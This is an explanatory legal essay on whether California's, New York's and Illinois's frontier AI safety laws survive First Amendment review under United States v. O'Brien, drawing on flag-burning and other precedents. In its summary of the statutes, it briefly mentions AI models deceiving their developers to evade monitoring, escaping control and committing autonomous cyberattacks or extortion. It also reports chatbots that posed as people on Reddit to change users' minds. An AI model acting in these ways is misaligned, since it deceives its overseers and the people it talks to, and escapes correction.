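# Are frontier AI safety duties "unrelated to the suppression of free expression"?

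## What frontier AI safety laws require and why courts ask about their purpose

Frontier AI safety laws regulate the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence models, to prevent disasters such as a biological attack or a large automated cyberattack. Three American states have enacted them: California and New York in 2025, and Illinois in 2026. The laws generally require developers to assess their models for dangerous capabilities, write and follow plans for managing the risks, publish much of what they find, and report serious incidents to the state.

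Much of what these models produce is text, and the First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from abridging the freedom of speech. Whether a model's output counts as anyone's speech is disputed. If it does, the constitutionality of a safety law depends heavily on the law's purpose. Under a test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the government may burden speech incidentally while pursuing an important goal, provided that the goal is "unrelated to the suppression of free expression". No court appears to have decided whether a duty to test a frontier model, or to follow a safety plan for one, meets that condition. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* describes a pending appeal by the AI company xAI, but that appeal challenges a different California statute, on disclosing training data.

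### Which models and which companies

All three states define a frontier model in nearly the same words. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "foundation model" as one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages.

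A frontier developer is anyone who trains such a model or begins to. The heavier duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue (affiliates included) in the previous calendar year. The law firm Crowell & Moring says in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* that only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold, with projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Defenders of the laws are likely to stress that these thresholds depend on computation and revenue, not on what a model will or will not write about.

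Only California's law is in force as of early December 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on December 19, 2025, after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment containing those changes on March 27, 2026. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, a date that still appeared in mid-November in Public.Law's copy of its definitions, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* (2026). Illinois followed when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the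 Bar on Frontier AI*. That law also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but two of its main duties don't begin until 2028.

### What the laws make developers do

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three statutes as built on one regulatory template. Its central requirement is that a large frontier developer "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework, which sets out the developer's technical and organisational protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. This is a protocol duty, meaning a legal duty to write, and usually to follow, a plan for managing a model's severe risks.

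The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the developer would regard a model's capabilities as potentially catastrophic, the mitigations it applies when a model crosses them, its use of outside assessors, its protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs) and its handling of risks from its internal use of a model. The wording differs slightly between states. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one.

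Frontier AI safety laws let each developer choose its own thresholds, assessments and mitigations instead of listing required tests. The developer must then "comply with" the framework it has written. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation in California. New York and Illinois set the same ceiling for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. The duty to assess a model for dangerous capabilities is therefore indirect. The company must describe how it assesses its models and then do what it described. The less testing its framework describes, the weaker this duty would seem to be.

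The same is true, more strikingly, of deployment. A deployment duty legally requires a developer to add safeguards to a model, or to withhold it, when its risk is too high. New York's legislature originally passed one. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version before the amendment, barred a large developer from releasing a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It also required the developer to put appropriate safeguards in place and to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The 2026 amendment replaced that article with the common template. None of the three laws now expressly forbids the release of a dangerous model. Each requires the framework to explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy, and a developer that has promised to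 withhold a model above a certain threshold must keep that promise.

New York and Illinois do attach an administrative condition to release. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without filing a current disclosure statement that lists the developer's names, addresses, principal owners and contacts.

| Kind of duty | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
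|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties January 1, 2028 |
| Testing | Through the framework | Through the framework | Through the framework |
| Protocol | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deployment | Only as the framework provides | Only as the framework provides, plus a filing | Only as the framework provides, plus a filing |
| Weight security | Through the framework | Through the framework | Through the framework |
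| Incident reporting | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Publication | Framework; report with each new model | Framework; report with each new model | Framework; report with each new model; audit findings |

The statutes directly spell out duties to report incidents and to publish. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to a state agency. The term covers deaths or injuries from the theft of model weights or from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises. It also covers a model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke that behaviour and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Illinois's 72-hour reporting window matches New York's and is much shorter than California's, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). All three states allow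 24 hours when an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury.

Publication duties differ because the state requires the developer itself to speak. A frontier developer must post a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model, including information such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. It may redact trade secrets and material whose release would endanger security, but it may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

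Illinois adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, who checks whether the developer has complied. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. From January 2027, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to summarise the assessments it made under its framework, but the Act does not require it to have a framework until January 2028. This gap may not matter much, since California already requires the same companies to have one.

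### The harm the laws define

Nearly every duty described so far refers back to a single phrase, "catastrophic risk". In SB 53 it means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or the model's storage, use or deployment, will "materially contribute" to one of two outcomes. The first is death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The second is more than $1 billion in damage to property, or loss of it, and a fall in the value of shares does not count. The harm must arise from a single incident, and the model must have done at least one of three things:

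1. It gave "expert-level assistance" with making or releasing a nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological weapon.
2. It acted with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and what it did was either a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it.
3. It evaded the control of its developer or user.

New York's codified definition, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), has the same three parts and figures, as does the definition in the Illinois act.

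The definition's most important exclusion for free speech covers information in a model's output that is "otherwise publicly accessible" in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. For example, a model that repeats a passage from a library book on toxicology does not create a catastrophic risk under the statute.

This exclusion helps the state because it shows that the legislature was worried about the danger a new machine adds and did not want to restrict existing knowledge. But it is also awkward for the state, because a law about a hazard like brake failure would not need an exclusion for public information. Including one here shows that the drafters thought some of the risk came from information.

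In its findings for SB 53, the legislature cites concern that advanced systems could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions", and gives hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. It also declares an intent to create more transparency. Neither aim sounds hostile to anyone's opinions, but that might not settle the matter. An earlier case that didn't involve computers helps show why.

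### The draft-card case

On March 31, 1966, David Paul O'Brien and three companions burned their draft registration certificates on the steps of the South Boston Courthouse. O'Brien said he had burned his because of his beliefs and knew he was breaking the law. Congress had amended the draft statute the year before to punish anyone who "knowingly destroys" or "knowingly mutilates" a certificate. O'Brien argued that the burning was symbolic speech and that Congress had passed the amendment to silence people like him. A federal appeals court held the amendment unconstitutional, reasoning that it must have been aimed at public protest because regulations already required men to carry their cards at all times. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed and reinstated O'Brien's conviction under the amendment, by a vote of 7–1 according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. O'Brien*.

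Chief Justice Earl Warren's opinion set out four requirements for a law that regulates conduct and, in doing so, restricts expression:

1. The government has the constitutional power to make the law.
2. The law furthers an important or substantial governmental interest.
3. That interest is unrelated to the suppression of free expression.
4. The law restricts speech no more than the interest requires.

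A governmental interest here is the harm a law seeks to prevent, or the good it seeks to secure, as a court identifies it. In O'Brien's case, the Court identified that interest as the smooth running of the draft. Draft cards proved that a man had registered, carried his local board's address and a reminder to report changes in his circumstances, and made forgery easier to trace. A burnt card could do none of this, so O'Brien would have done the same damage to the draft system if he had burned his card alone in his kitchen. The Court stressed that it was upholding his conviction only for this "noncommunicative impact."

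Warren contrasted *O'Brien*, the draft-card case, with *Stromberg v. California* (1931), in which the Court struck down part of a state law against displaying a flag as a sign of opposition to organised government. The supposed harm in *Stromberg* lay entirely in the message. The *O'Brien* opinion distinguished the draft-card case from one in which the government's interest arises "in some measure" because the communication bound up with the conduct "is itself thought to be harmful". The phrase "in some measure" matters a good deal for AI. Read literally, it would cover a law with several purposes if even one of them depended on the harmfulness of a communication.

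Justice Harlan joined the opinion but wanted to leave room for First Amendment challenges to the rare law that meets all four requirements and still, in practice, prevents a speaker from reaching any significant audience. That exception did not apply to O'Brien, who had plenty of other ways to oppose the war.

### Two levels of scrutiny

The third requirement sorts laws between two standards of review, and the standards are far apart.

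Suppose a city forbids loudspeakers above a certain volume after ten at night. The rule burdens political speeches and dance music alike, and the city can justify it by people's need for sleep, without referring to what anyone is saying. Lawyers call such a law content-neutral. If the city instead forbade loudspeakers only for speeches about the war, the law would be content-based, which means that it applies because of the topic, idea or message expressed, or that the government can justify it only by referring to that topic, idea or message. If the city allowed speeches in favour of the war and banned those against it, the law would also be viewpoint-based, which is a more serious form of content discrimination.

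Content-neutral laws that burden speech generally receive intermediate scrutiny. The government must show an important interest, and the law must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. *O'Brien* is a version of this standard. Despite the strict wording of its fourth requirement, later decisions, including *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), made clear that the government need not choose the least restrictive means available. Many laws survive this level of review. Content-based laws generally receive strict scrutiny, which most laws fail. It requires the government to show a compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to serve it.

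A law that fails the third requirement is therefore not automatically struck down, but a court will usually apply strict scrutiny instead of the easier standard. A law confined to kinds of speech with little constitutional protection, such as incitement and true threats, can escape strict scrutiny. A harmless purpose does not guarantee the easier standard either, because *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015) made the wording of a law a separate ground for treating it as content-based.

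A hypothetical testing duty, simpler than anything in the three statutes, shows why this matters. A state would require every large frontier developer to test before release whether a new model can help an untrained person make a biological weapon. The developer's staff would ask the model about obtaining, growing and spreading a pathogen, and biologists would grade the answers.

The state will describe its interest as preventing deaths from disease. If a court accepts that this interest is unrelated to expression, it will apply intermediate scrutiny to the duty, and the state will have a good chance of winning. Preventing an epidemic is plainly important, and the burden on speech looks modest because a developer that must test before release can still publish almost anything.

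A challenger will describe the same interest as keeping certain information from people who ask for it, and can point out that the graders mark the model on what its sentences convey. If the court accepts this description, the duty probably gets strict scrutiny, and questions that hardly mattered before could threaten the law. The state would have to explain why the duty covers a company with $600 million in revenue but not one with $400 million, if both have models that give the same answer. It would also have to explain why it could not have guarded laboratories or screened DNA orders instead. The state might still win, since it is hard to think of an interest more compelling than preventing mass death. But it would have to defend every line the legislature drew, and legislatures draw many lines for convenience.

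Both descriptions are accurate, which makes the question difficult. Trying to prevent deaths from anthrax is not censorship, and a state can do so without opposing any idea. Yet those deaths may occur because a model wrote instructions that someone read, understood and followed. The harm in United States v. O'Brien did not depend on communication in this way, because burning a draft card made it useless to the draft board even if nobody watched. A recipe for a pathogen does no harm until someone reads it.

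The puzzle is most serious for the weapons provision of SB 53. It matters much less when a model escapes its developer's control, or shuts down a power grid by sending commands to other machines, where there may be no human reader. But the autonomous-conduct provision also covers extortion and theft by false pretence, which a model would ordinarily commit by telling somebody something.

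## How courts decide what a law is for

The purpose of a law can mean the governmental interest it serves or the motives of individual legislators, their private reasons for voting for it. A senator might vote for a lower speed limit to save lives or because a donor sells speed cameras, but the governmental interest is road safety either way. The third O'Brien requirement concerns the governmental interest, and in O'Brien, the draft-card case, the Court took care to distinguish that interest from legislators' motives.

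### The rule on motive

David O'Brien argued that Congress had meant to silence protesters. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that it would not strike down an otherwise constitutional law because of "an alleged illicit legislative motive". What leads one member of Congress to make a speech about a bill may not be what leads scores of others to vote for it, and the justices thought the stakes too high for guesswork. They also thought it would be futile to strike down the law because of what somebody had said about it, since Congress could pass exactly the same words again after a "wiser" speech.

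The rule has limits. Judges consult legislators' statements when they interpret a statute, because a mistake there does less harm. A few constitutional questions also require judges to examine a law's purpose, such as whether it is a bill of attainder, which punishes particular people without a trial. And a law's inevitable effect can make it unconstitutional, whatever legislators intended. That is how the Court explained *Gomillion v. Lightfoot* (1960), a case about redrawn city boundaries that allegedly deprived Black residents of their vote.

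O'Brien's evidence came mainly from statements by Senator Thurmond and Representatives Rivers and Bray. Hardly anyone else had discussed the amendment, and the House passed the bill by 393 votes to 1. The Court said that if it were to examine purpose, it would also have to consider the "more authoritative" reports of the two armed services committees, which it printed in an appendix.

Those reports also contain passages that weaken the government's case. The Senate committee complained of "dissident persons who disapprove of national policy", and the House committee of people who openly defied the government and encouraged others to do the same. The Court acknowledged these passages but concluded that the committees feared disruption to the draft. Kenneth Karst disagreed in *O'Brien, United States v. 391 U.S. 367 (1968)*, writing that the legislative history made clear that Congress was aiming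 at antiwar protest. Whether or not Karst is right about the history, the Court upheld the amendment because its text served an interest unrelated to protest.

### Kagan's search for hidden motives

In *Private Speech, Public Purpose* (1996), Elena Kagan argued that motive matters far more in free speech law than the *O'Brien* opinion suggests. Kagan was then a law professor and has sat on the Supreme Court since 2010. Legislators can easily give a respectable reason for a law they passed to silence opponents, and judges can't easily show that the reason is false. But judges can use objective rules as proxies for motive, treating the kinds of law that censors tend to write with more suspicion. On Kagan's reading, this is why laws that single out a topic or opinion usually receive strict scrutiny. She thinks the justices' decisions read as if they were designed this way, though she does not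 think the justices planned it.

Kagan's main example is *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992). The city charged a juvenile under a local ordinance for burning a cross on a Black family's property. The state's highest court interpreted the ordinance to cover only "fighting words" (insults likely to provoke immediate violence) based on race, religion or gender. The city could have banned all fighting words, but the Supreme Court struck down this narrower ban. If the only concern were how much speech a law suppresses, the narrower ban should have been easier to defend. She argues that the city's choice of which fighting words to punish suggested hostility to particular ideas.

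She considers it improper for officials to restrict speech because they disapprove of an idea, because the public dislikes it, or because it threatens their hold on office. She contrasts these motives with "harm-based" ones, such as preventing a riot or preventing violence that a speaker might persuade someone to commit. Her test is whether the government would have treated ideas it liked in the same way if they caused the same harm.

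A duty to test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen passes this test easily, because a state would want to stop the recipe whatever the politics of the person asking. But a legitimate motive does not by itself satisfy the third O'Brien requirement. Kagan points out that courts usually demand a stronger justification when a law rests on the effects of what speech communicates, even if no legislator was hostile to any idea. California could have legitimate motives and still have an interest that depends on what a model's words convey.

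Kagan called this "primarily a descriptive theory". The New York Times noted in 2015 that it is not clear she believes in the approach she identified.

### Laws with more than one purpose

Legislatures often have several purposes at once. Kagan considers a law tainted if hostility to an idea played any part in it, but the Supreme Court has been more lenient.

*Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986) concerned a city ordinance in Washington State that barred cinemas showing sexually explicit films from locating within 1,000 feet of homes, churches, parks and schools. The trial judge found that the city council's "predominate" concern was with the secondary effects of adult cinemas, such as crime and falling property values, and not with the films' content. The appeals court held that the ordinance would still be invalid if a wish to restrict speech had been even one motivating factor. The Supreme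 Court rejected that standard as inconsistent with *O'Brien*. It held that the finding about the council's predominate concern was enough for the ordinance to be reviewed as if it were content-neutral.

Justice William Brennan, dissenting, noted that the council had added its statement of reasons after the cinema owners sued. Some of those reasons had little to do with crime or house prices, such as the claim that adult businesses on main roads gave pornography "an impression of legitimacy". That is an objection to an idea gaining acceptance, so the law would probably have failed Kagan's test. Kagan worried that under the *Renton* approach judges must either investigate motive directly, which is hard, or accept any plausible explanation a city gives.

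In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), the Supreme Court split over how to read Congress's findings in a law that required cable companies to carry local broadcast stations. In the findings, Congress praised those stations as sources of local news, public affairs and educational programmes. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for a five-justice majority, held that this praise showed only that Congress thought broadcasting worth preserving. He concluded that Congress's "overriding objective" was to keep free television available to the 40 percent of Americans without cable, regardless of what the stations showed.

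Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the four dissenters on this point, thought the same findings showed a preference for certain kinds of programme over others. She accepted that Congress might also have had neutral purposes, but said that a permissible justification did not make it less improper to rely partly on an impermissible one. The Court faced mixed purposes again in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) and was satisfied that Congress would have passed the law for its neutral reason alone.

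In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court used the legislature's stated purposes as evidence against the law. Vermont had restricted the sale and use of records showing which drugs each doctor prescribed when the purpose was to market drugs. Drug companies used the records to tailor their sales pitches. The legislature had declared that the goals of marketing were "often in conflict with the goals of the state" and that the marketplace for ideas about medicines was "frequently one-sided". Kennedy, writing for six justices, cited *O'Brien* to say that a law's inevitable effect can make it unconstitutional, and added that courts may also consider its stated purposes. He concluded that Vermont was trying to weaken one side's message. Kagan, by then a justice, joined Justice Stephen Breyer's dissent, which treated the law as ordinary economic regulation.

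*Sorrell* does not quite contradict the draft-card case. A legislature enacts its formal findings, so a court that relies on them does not have to guess the motives of many legislators who never spoke. Vermont's operative provisions also singled out marketing, so the findings confirmed what the text already suggested. The law in *Turner* was neutral in its terms, and a majority gave ambiguous findings an innocent reading. But Kennedy warned in that case that a neutral text would not save a law whose "manifest purpose" was to regulate speech because of its message.

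### The evidence on California's law

A court deciding what SB 53 is for would probably begin with its **operative text**, the provisions that define terms and create duties. The Supreme Court began there in *O'Brien*, comparing the draft-card amendment to a law against destroying drivers' licences and noting that the amendment covered private as well as public destruction. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of deaths, injuries and property damage. A developer must also plan for the theft of model weights and for risks from its own internal use of a model, which could arise even if no outsider read the model's output. None of these provisions depends on anyone's opinion. A challenger would quote the law's reference to "expert-level assistance" with weapons, because a language model usually assists with words.

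Exemptions show which forms of a harm the legislature was willing to tolerate. Kagan gives the example of *City of Cincinnati v. Discovery Network* (1993). Cincinnati wanted safer and tidier pavements, so it banned 62 of the city's roughly 1,500 newsracks because they held commercial handbills. The remaining racks were just as untidy, and the city lost. Vermont had a similar problem in *Sorrell*, where it claimed to be protecting doctors' privacy but let pharmacies share the same records for almost any purpose except marketing.

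SB 53 excludes information that is already publicly accessible in much the same form. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on September 11, lists this exclusion among several changes that responded to the bill's opponents. A better reason, also in the analysis, is that an expert group convened by the governor had advised lawmakers to concentrate on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds beyond older technologies such as search engines. The staff wrote that a search engine might direct someone to information about the deadliest pathogens, while a frontier model could guide that person through making a previously unknown one.

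A challenger would reply that applying the exclusion requires reading what a model wrote and comparing it with what others have published. That may matter a good deal to whether the statute's text is content-based, but the exclusion seems to help California more than it hurts as evidence of purpose.

The revenue threshold leaves a different gap. Business groups told the committee that small companies can also build dangerous models, and that the bill should focus on a model's risk instead of its developer's size. A court might therefore doubt how seriously the state takes the danger. But the legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and it acknowledged that their models might need regulating later. That reason looks like sympathy for small businesses, and it is hard to see what idea the threshold would suppress.

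The **stated findings**, which AGORA reproduces, mostly help the state. The legislature named hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as risks. It also found that prompt incident reports help officials respond to threats, and that developers' voluntary reporting was not consistent enough to protect the public. It did not mention misinformation, persuasion or political bias. A challenger could quote its findings that transparency would improve "public trust" and "competition", which concern what people know and believe about AI companies. But those findings describe an interest in giving the public more information, so they are weak support for a claim of suppression. They also justify a duty to publish a safety plan better than a duty to follow one. To defend the duty to follow it, California would do better to cite the legislature's statement that "collective safety" depends partly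 on developers taking due care.

A challenger would find the best quotations in the legislative record. In the September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff began their account of malicious uses by calling generative AI "a potent force for creating and spreading propaganda and misinformation". They warned that much of the population could become susceptible to "the preferred message of a handful of powerful actors". They also described an experiment in which chatbots posed as people on Reddit to change users' minds, including one that claimed to be a Black man and criticised the Black Lives Matter movement. Such manipulation, they wrote, could "undermine democratic institutions" at scale. These worries are about what people might come to believe, and they appear in a committee document, a kind of source that the Court in *O'Brien* ranked above floor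 speeches.

California has several answers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), prepared for a July 16 hearing, contains nearly the same passages, but in a general introduction to AI that also covers topics such as flattery by chatbots. The bill regulated none of that in July or in September. In discussing what it did regulate, the staff wrote about pathogens, malware and models that commit crimes or evade control. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) helps California more, because its background section describes the danger as an engineered pandemic or disrupted infrastructure and doesn't mention propaganda. In Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025), the Assembly committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, described the basis of the bill as making developers define, publish and follow their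 own safety protocols. Under *O'Brien*, however, one member's remark should count for little, just as a hostile remark would.

The July bill listed a model's ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack" as a dangerous capability. The enacted law covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. Legislators therefore removed language that could have applied to a model that only explained something to a human hacker. They kept the equivalent language for weapons, which makes it harder for California to argue that the whole law is about what machines do rather than what they tell people.

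New York changed its law more dramatically in 2026, when it removed the original ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. The amendment also reduced the penalties, which had been up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. A challenger could use the first version to argue that lawmakers wanted to keep certain outputs from the public. But even that version was aimed at much the same disasters as California's bill, as the California committee's staff noted. Courts would give more weight to this sequence of enacted texts than to speeches by the bill's sponsors.

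Finally, judges consider the **interest that government lawyers assert in court**, and often accept it. Kagan observes that the *O'Brien* Court professed not to care whether the asserted interest matched the real one. But lawyers can damage their own case. In its *R.A.V.* brief, St. Paul said the ordinance showed that hate speech "is not condoned by the majority", and the Court treated this as confirmation of the city's hostility. In *Kennedy v. Bremerton School District* (2022), the Court said that a justification for interfering with First Amendment rights must be genuine and not invented for the litigation. California's lawyers would be wise to rely on weapons, autonomous attacks and loss of control, which match the statute's definition, and to leave propaganda out of their briefs.

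### The same duties with different findings

Suppose California passed SB 53 again, word for word, but added a finding that frontier models spread misinformation and have political biases that mislead voters. The thresholds, duties and penalties would be the same, so a developer would do the same work to comply.

Identical laws could be classified differently depending on why they were passed. Kagan imagines two cities with identical bans on child pornography. City A passed its ban because it believed that viewers become more likely to abuse children, and City B because producing the material involves abusing children. On the narrower understanding of secondary effects, only City B's law is content-neutral, because the harm it targets does not depend on how viewers react.

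For the altered SB 53, much would depend on which precedent a judge found closest. Under *Renton*, the state would probably still get the easier standard of review if preventing physical harm remained the predominate concern. The *Turner* majority's search for an overriding objective supports the same result. Under O'Connor's approach, the added finding would be very damaging. A challenger would also cite *Sorrell*. California could reply that the new finding, unlike Vermont's, would not explain anything its law does, since political bias alone does not create a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

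Replacing the physical-harm findings entirely with complaints about models' political answers would be much riskier for the state. A judge would see that the same legislature had given the attorney general power to seek penalties from the companies that make the models, and could reasonably suspect that the safety duties were meant as leverage over those answers. Developers might suspect the same and change their models' political answers to avoid attention.

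A serious objection to treating identical duties differently is that the legislature could delete the offending finding and pass the law again, leaving the developer's burden unchanged. That futility troubled the Court in *O'Brien*. Strict scrutiny would then mainly punish legislatures for candid findings, and careful drafters would learn to say less.

The objection is strong against using a stray speech to condemn a law, but weaker against using enacted findings. A legislature votes on its findings, and they can influence how officials enforce a law and how judges interpret its vaguer terms. A developer has good reason to care whether the official enforcing its safety plan is supposed to worry about anthrax or election coverage. So classifying a law differently because of its findings seems defensible when they explain something in the text or make officials more likely to use the law against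 particular opinions. It is much harder to defend when the finding is one careless sentence unrelated to the provisions that follow.

Applying Kagan's test means asking whether California would have passed the same law if the models' supposed bias had favoured the legislature's own majority. If the misinformation finding had replaced the others, nobody could be confident of the answer. But California would almost certainly still have passed SB 53 as enacted, because an engineered pathogen would be just as dangerous whatever the model's politics.

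## Whether the harm depends on a message reaching someone

A legislature can want to stop a pathogen recipe without disliking anyone's opinions, but the recipe still does its harm by conveying information to someone. In *O'Brien*, Chief Justice Warren treated separately laws that arise because a communication "is itself thought to be harmful", and that phrase does not require hostility to an idea.

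In *Stromberg*, Warren's example, displaying the flag injured nobody. California could only have feared that people would see it, understand its message and perhaps agree.

The draft-card amendment differed in scope as well as purpose. It covered anyone who knowingly destroyed a card, even somebody else's, whether or not they meant to express anything by it. But a draft card is itself a means of communication, and burning one did harm by destroying the information on it. The U.S. Supreme Court evidently didn't think this meant the government was interested in suppressing expression, since the information was lost whatever the burning meant to the crowd. So an interest can be closely tied to information and still satisfy the third requirement. The requirement becomes hard to meet when the harm comes from what the regulated act communicates.

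### Burning a flag in public and in private

The leading application of the third requirement is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Texas v. Johnson* (1989). About 100 demonstrators marched through Dallas during the 1984 Republican National Convention, chanting and staging "die-ins" at company offices to dramatise nuclear war. Some spray-painted walls and knocked over potted plants, but Gregory Lee Johnson did not. Another protester took an American flag from a pole outside one of the buildings and gave it to Johnson, who doused it with kerosene and burned it in front of City Hall while the others chanted insults at it. Nobody was injured or threatened, though several witnesses testified that the burning had seriously offended them.

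Texas charged only Johnson, and only with desecrating a venerated object. State law defined desecration as physically mistreating the flag in a way that the person "knows will seriously offend" someone likely to see or discover the act. Johnson was convicted, sentenced to one year in prison, and fined $2,000. Texas's highest criminal court reversed the conviction, and the Supreme Court affirmed that decision, 5–4.

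Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, first asked whether the burning was expressive, and Texas conceded that it was. He then asked whether the state's interest in punishing it was related to suppressing expression. If it was not, the easier *O'Brien* standard would apply. Brennan also noted that the facts might not involve the asserted interest at all, in which case the court would disregard that interest without needing to classify it.

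The Court found that the first of Texas's two asserted interests, preventing breaches of the peace, was not at stake. The state admitted that no breach had occurred during the burning or in response to it. Its only evidence of how people reacted was testimony from those who took offence. It pointed to the marchers' earlier disorder but had charged nobody for it. Its remaining argument was that an audience that takes serious offence is likely to turn violent. Brennan would not presume this, because free speech often serves its purpose by making people angry. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a state must examine whether, in the circumstances, the speaker was trying to produce imminent lawless action and was likely to succeed. Johnson also had not personally insulted anyone in a way that invited a fist fight. Texas had a separate law against breaches of the peace, which suggested that it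 could keep order without punishing flag burners.

Since the first interest was not at stake, the Court never decided whether a fear of audience violence is "related to expression". Johnson had argued that it is, because any violence would result from his message. Brennan replied in a footnote that this argument might treat preventing violence too much like preventing offence, but he left the question open. A state defending a frontier AI law could therefore draw an argument from the footnote, since such laws define catastrophic risk by deaths and damage rather than hurt feelings, but it could not cite the footnote as precedent.

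The second interest was preserving the flag as a symbol of nationhood and national unity. Texas seemed to fear that people who saw a burning flag would think the flag stood for something worse, or that the nation was not united. Brennan wrote that these concerns "blossom only when" someone's treatment of the flag communicates a message. The interest was therefore related to suppressing expression, so *O'Brien* did not apply, and the conviction could not survive "the most exacting scrutiny".

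Brennan supported this conclusion by noting that a person who burned a worn-out flag to dispose of it would have broken no Texas law, even though the flag would have been destroyed just the same. Texas replied that its statute depended on the offender's intent, not on how the crowd reacted. Brennan answered that a law about intent alone would have little reason to require a likely audience. Rehnquist, dissenting in *Texas v. Johnson* (1989), argued that the flag's unique position over more than 200 years justified the ban. That is a reason to think the state's interest is important, but the interest still depends on what a burning flag conveys.

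The majority said it was not protecting theft. Texas had not prosecuted Johnson for stealing the flag, trespassing or committing arson, and nothing in the opinion would excuse a person who stole a flag to make a point. The owner would lose the flag whatever message the thief intended.

Congress responded with the Flag Protection Act of 1989, which did not mention giving offence. It punished anyone who knowingly burned, defaced or trampled on a flag, or mistreated it in certain other ways, with an exception for disposing of a worn or soiled one. Protesters burned flags on the steps of the US Capitol and in Seattle, where they were protesting against the Act itself. In *United States v. Eichman* (1990), the government told the U.S. Supreme Court that Congress wanted to protect the flag's physical integrity in all circumstances, regardless of the protester's intent or onlookers' feelings.

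The same five justices rejected this argument. The government cared about the physical condition of a privately owned flag because of the flag's value as a symbol, and burning one piece of cloth does not damage a symbol. Brennan observed that secretly destroying a flag in one's basement would leave the flag's recognised meaning intact. In the draft-card case, by contrast, burning a card in private would have done all the damage the government was worried about.

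The Act's wording also counted against it. Verbs such as "defile" and "trample" imply disrespect, and the exception protected a traditionally patriotic way of destroying a flag. The Act did not prohibit flying a flag in a storm, even though this can damage its physical integrity. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Reply Brief for the United States* called destroying the flag "an assault on the shared values that bind our national community", an injury people can suffer only if they understand what the destruction means.

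Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting for four justices, asked more narrowly whether the interest was unrelated to suppressing the *ideas* that the speaker wanted to express. A state worried about a nerve-gas recipe would have a strong case under this test, because it does not object to any idea. Its case would be weaker under the majority's test, which is whether the interest depends on communication.

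*Eichman* shows that a legislature cannot make its interest noncommunicative just by describing the harm in physical terms. Still, a frontier AI law differs from the flag cases, where the message was the harm. The flag's physical condition mattered to Congress only because of what people would think. A death from anthrax matters in its own right, even if one of its causes was a sentence that taught the killer the method.

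### John Hart Ely's question

The constitutional scholar John Hart Ely proposed a way to find the line in a 1975 essay on flag desecration. Since 1969 the Supreme Court had reversed the convictions of flag desecrators three times, each time avoiding a broad ruling that the First Amendment protects what they did. Ely found a more stable framework in decisions from the last years of the Warren Court. Under it, a judge asks whether the harm the state wants to prevent comes from the defendant's communication, particularly from how people can be expected to react to the message, or would arise even if the conduct communicated nothing.

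In practice, the judge imagines the same act without its meaning and checks whether the harm remains. The draft system would still have lost O'Brien's draft card even if nobody could tell why he was burning it. But Texas's only remaining concern would have been the danger from the fire if nobody could tell that Johnson was burning a flag.

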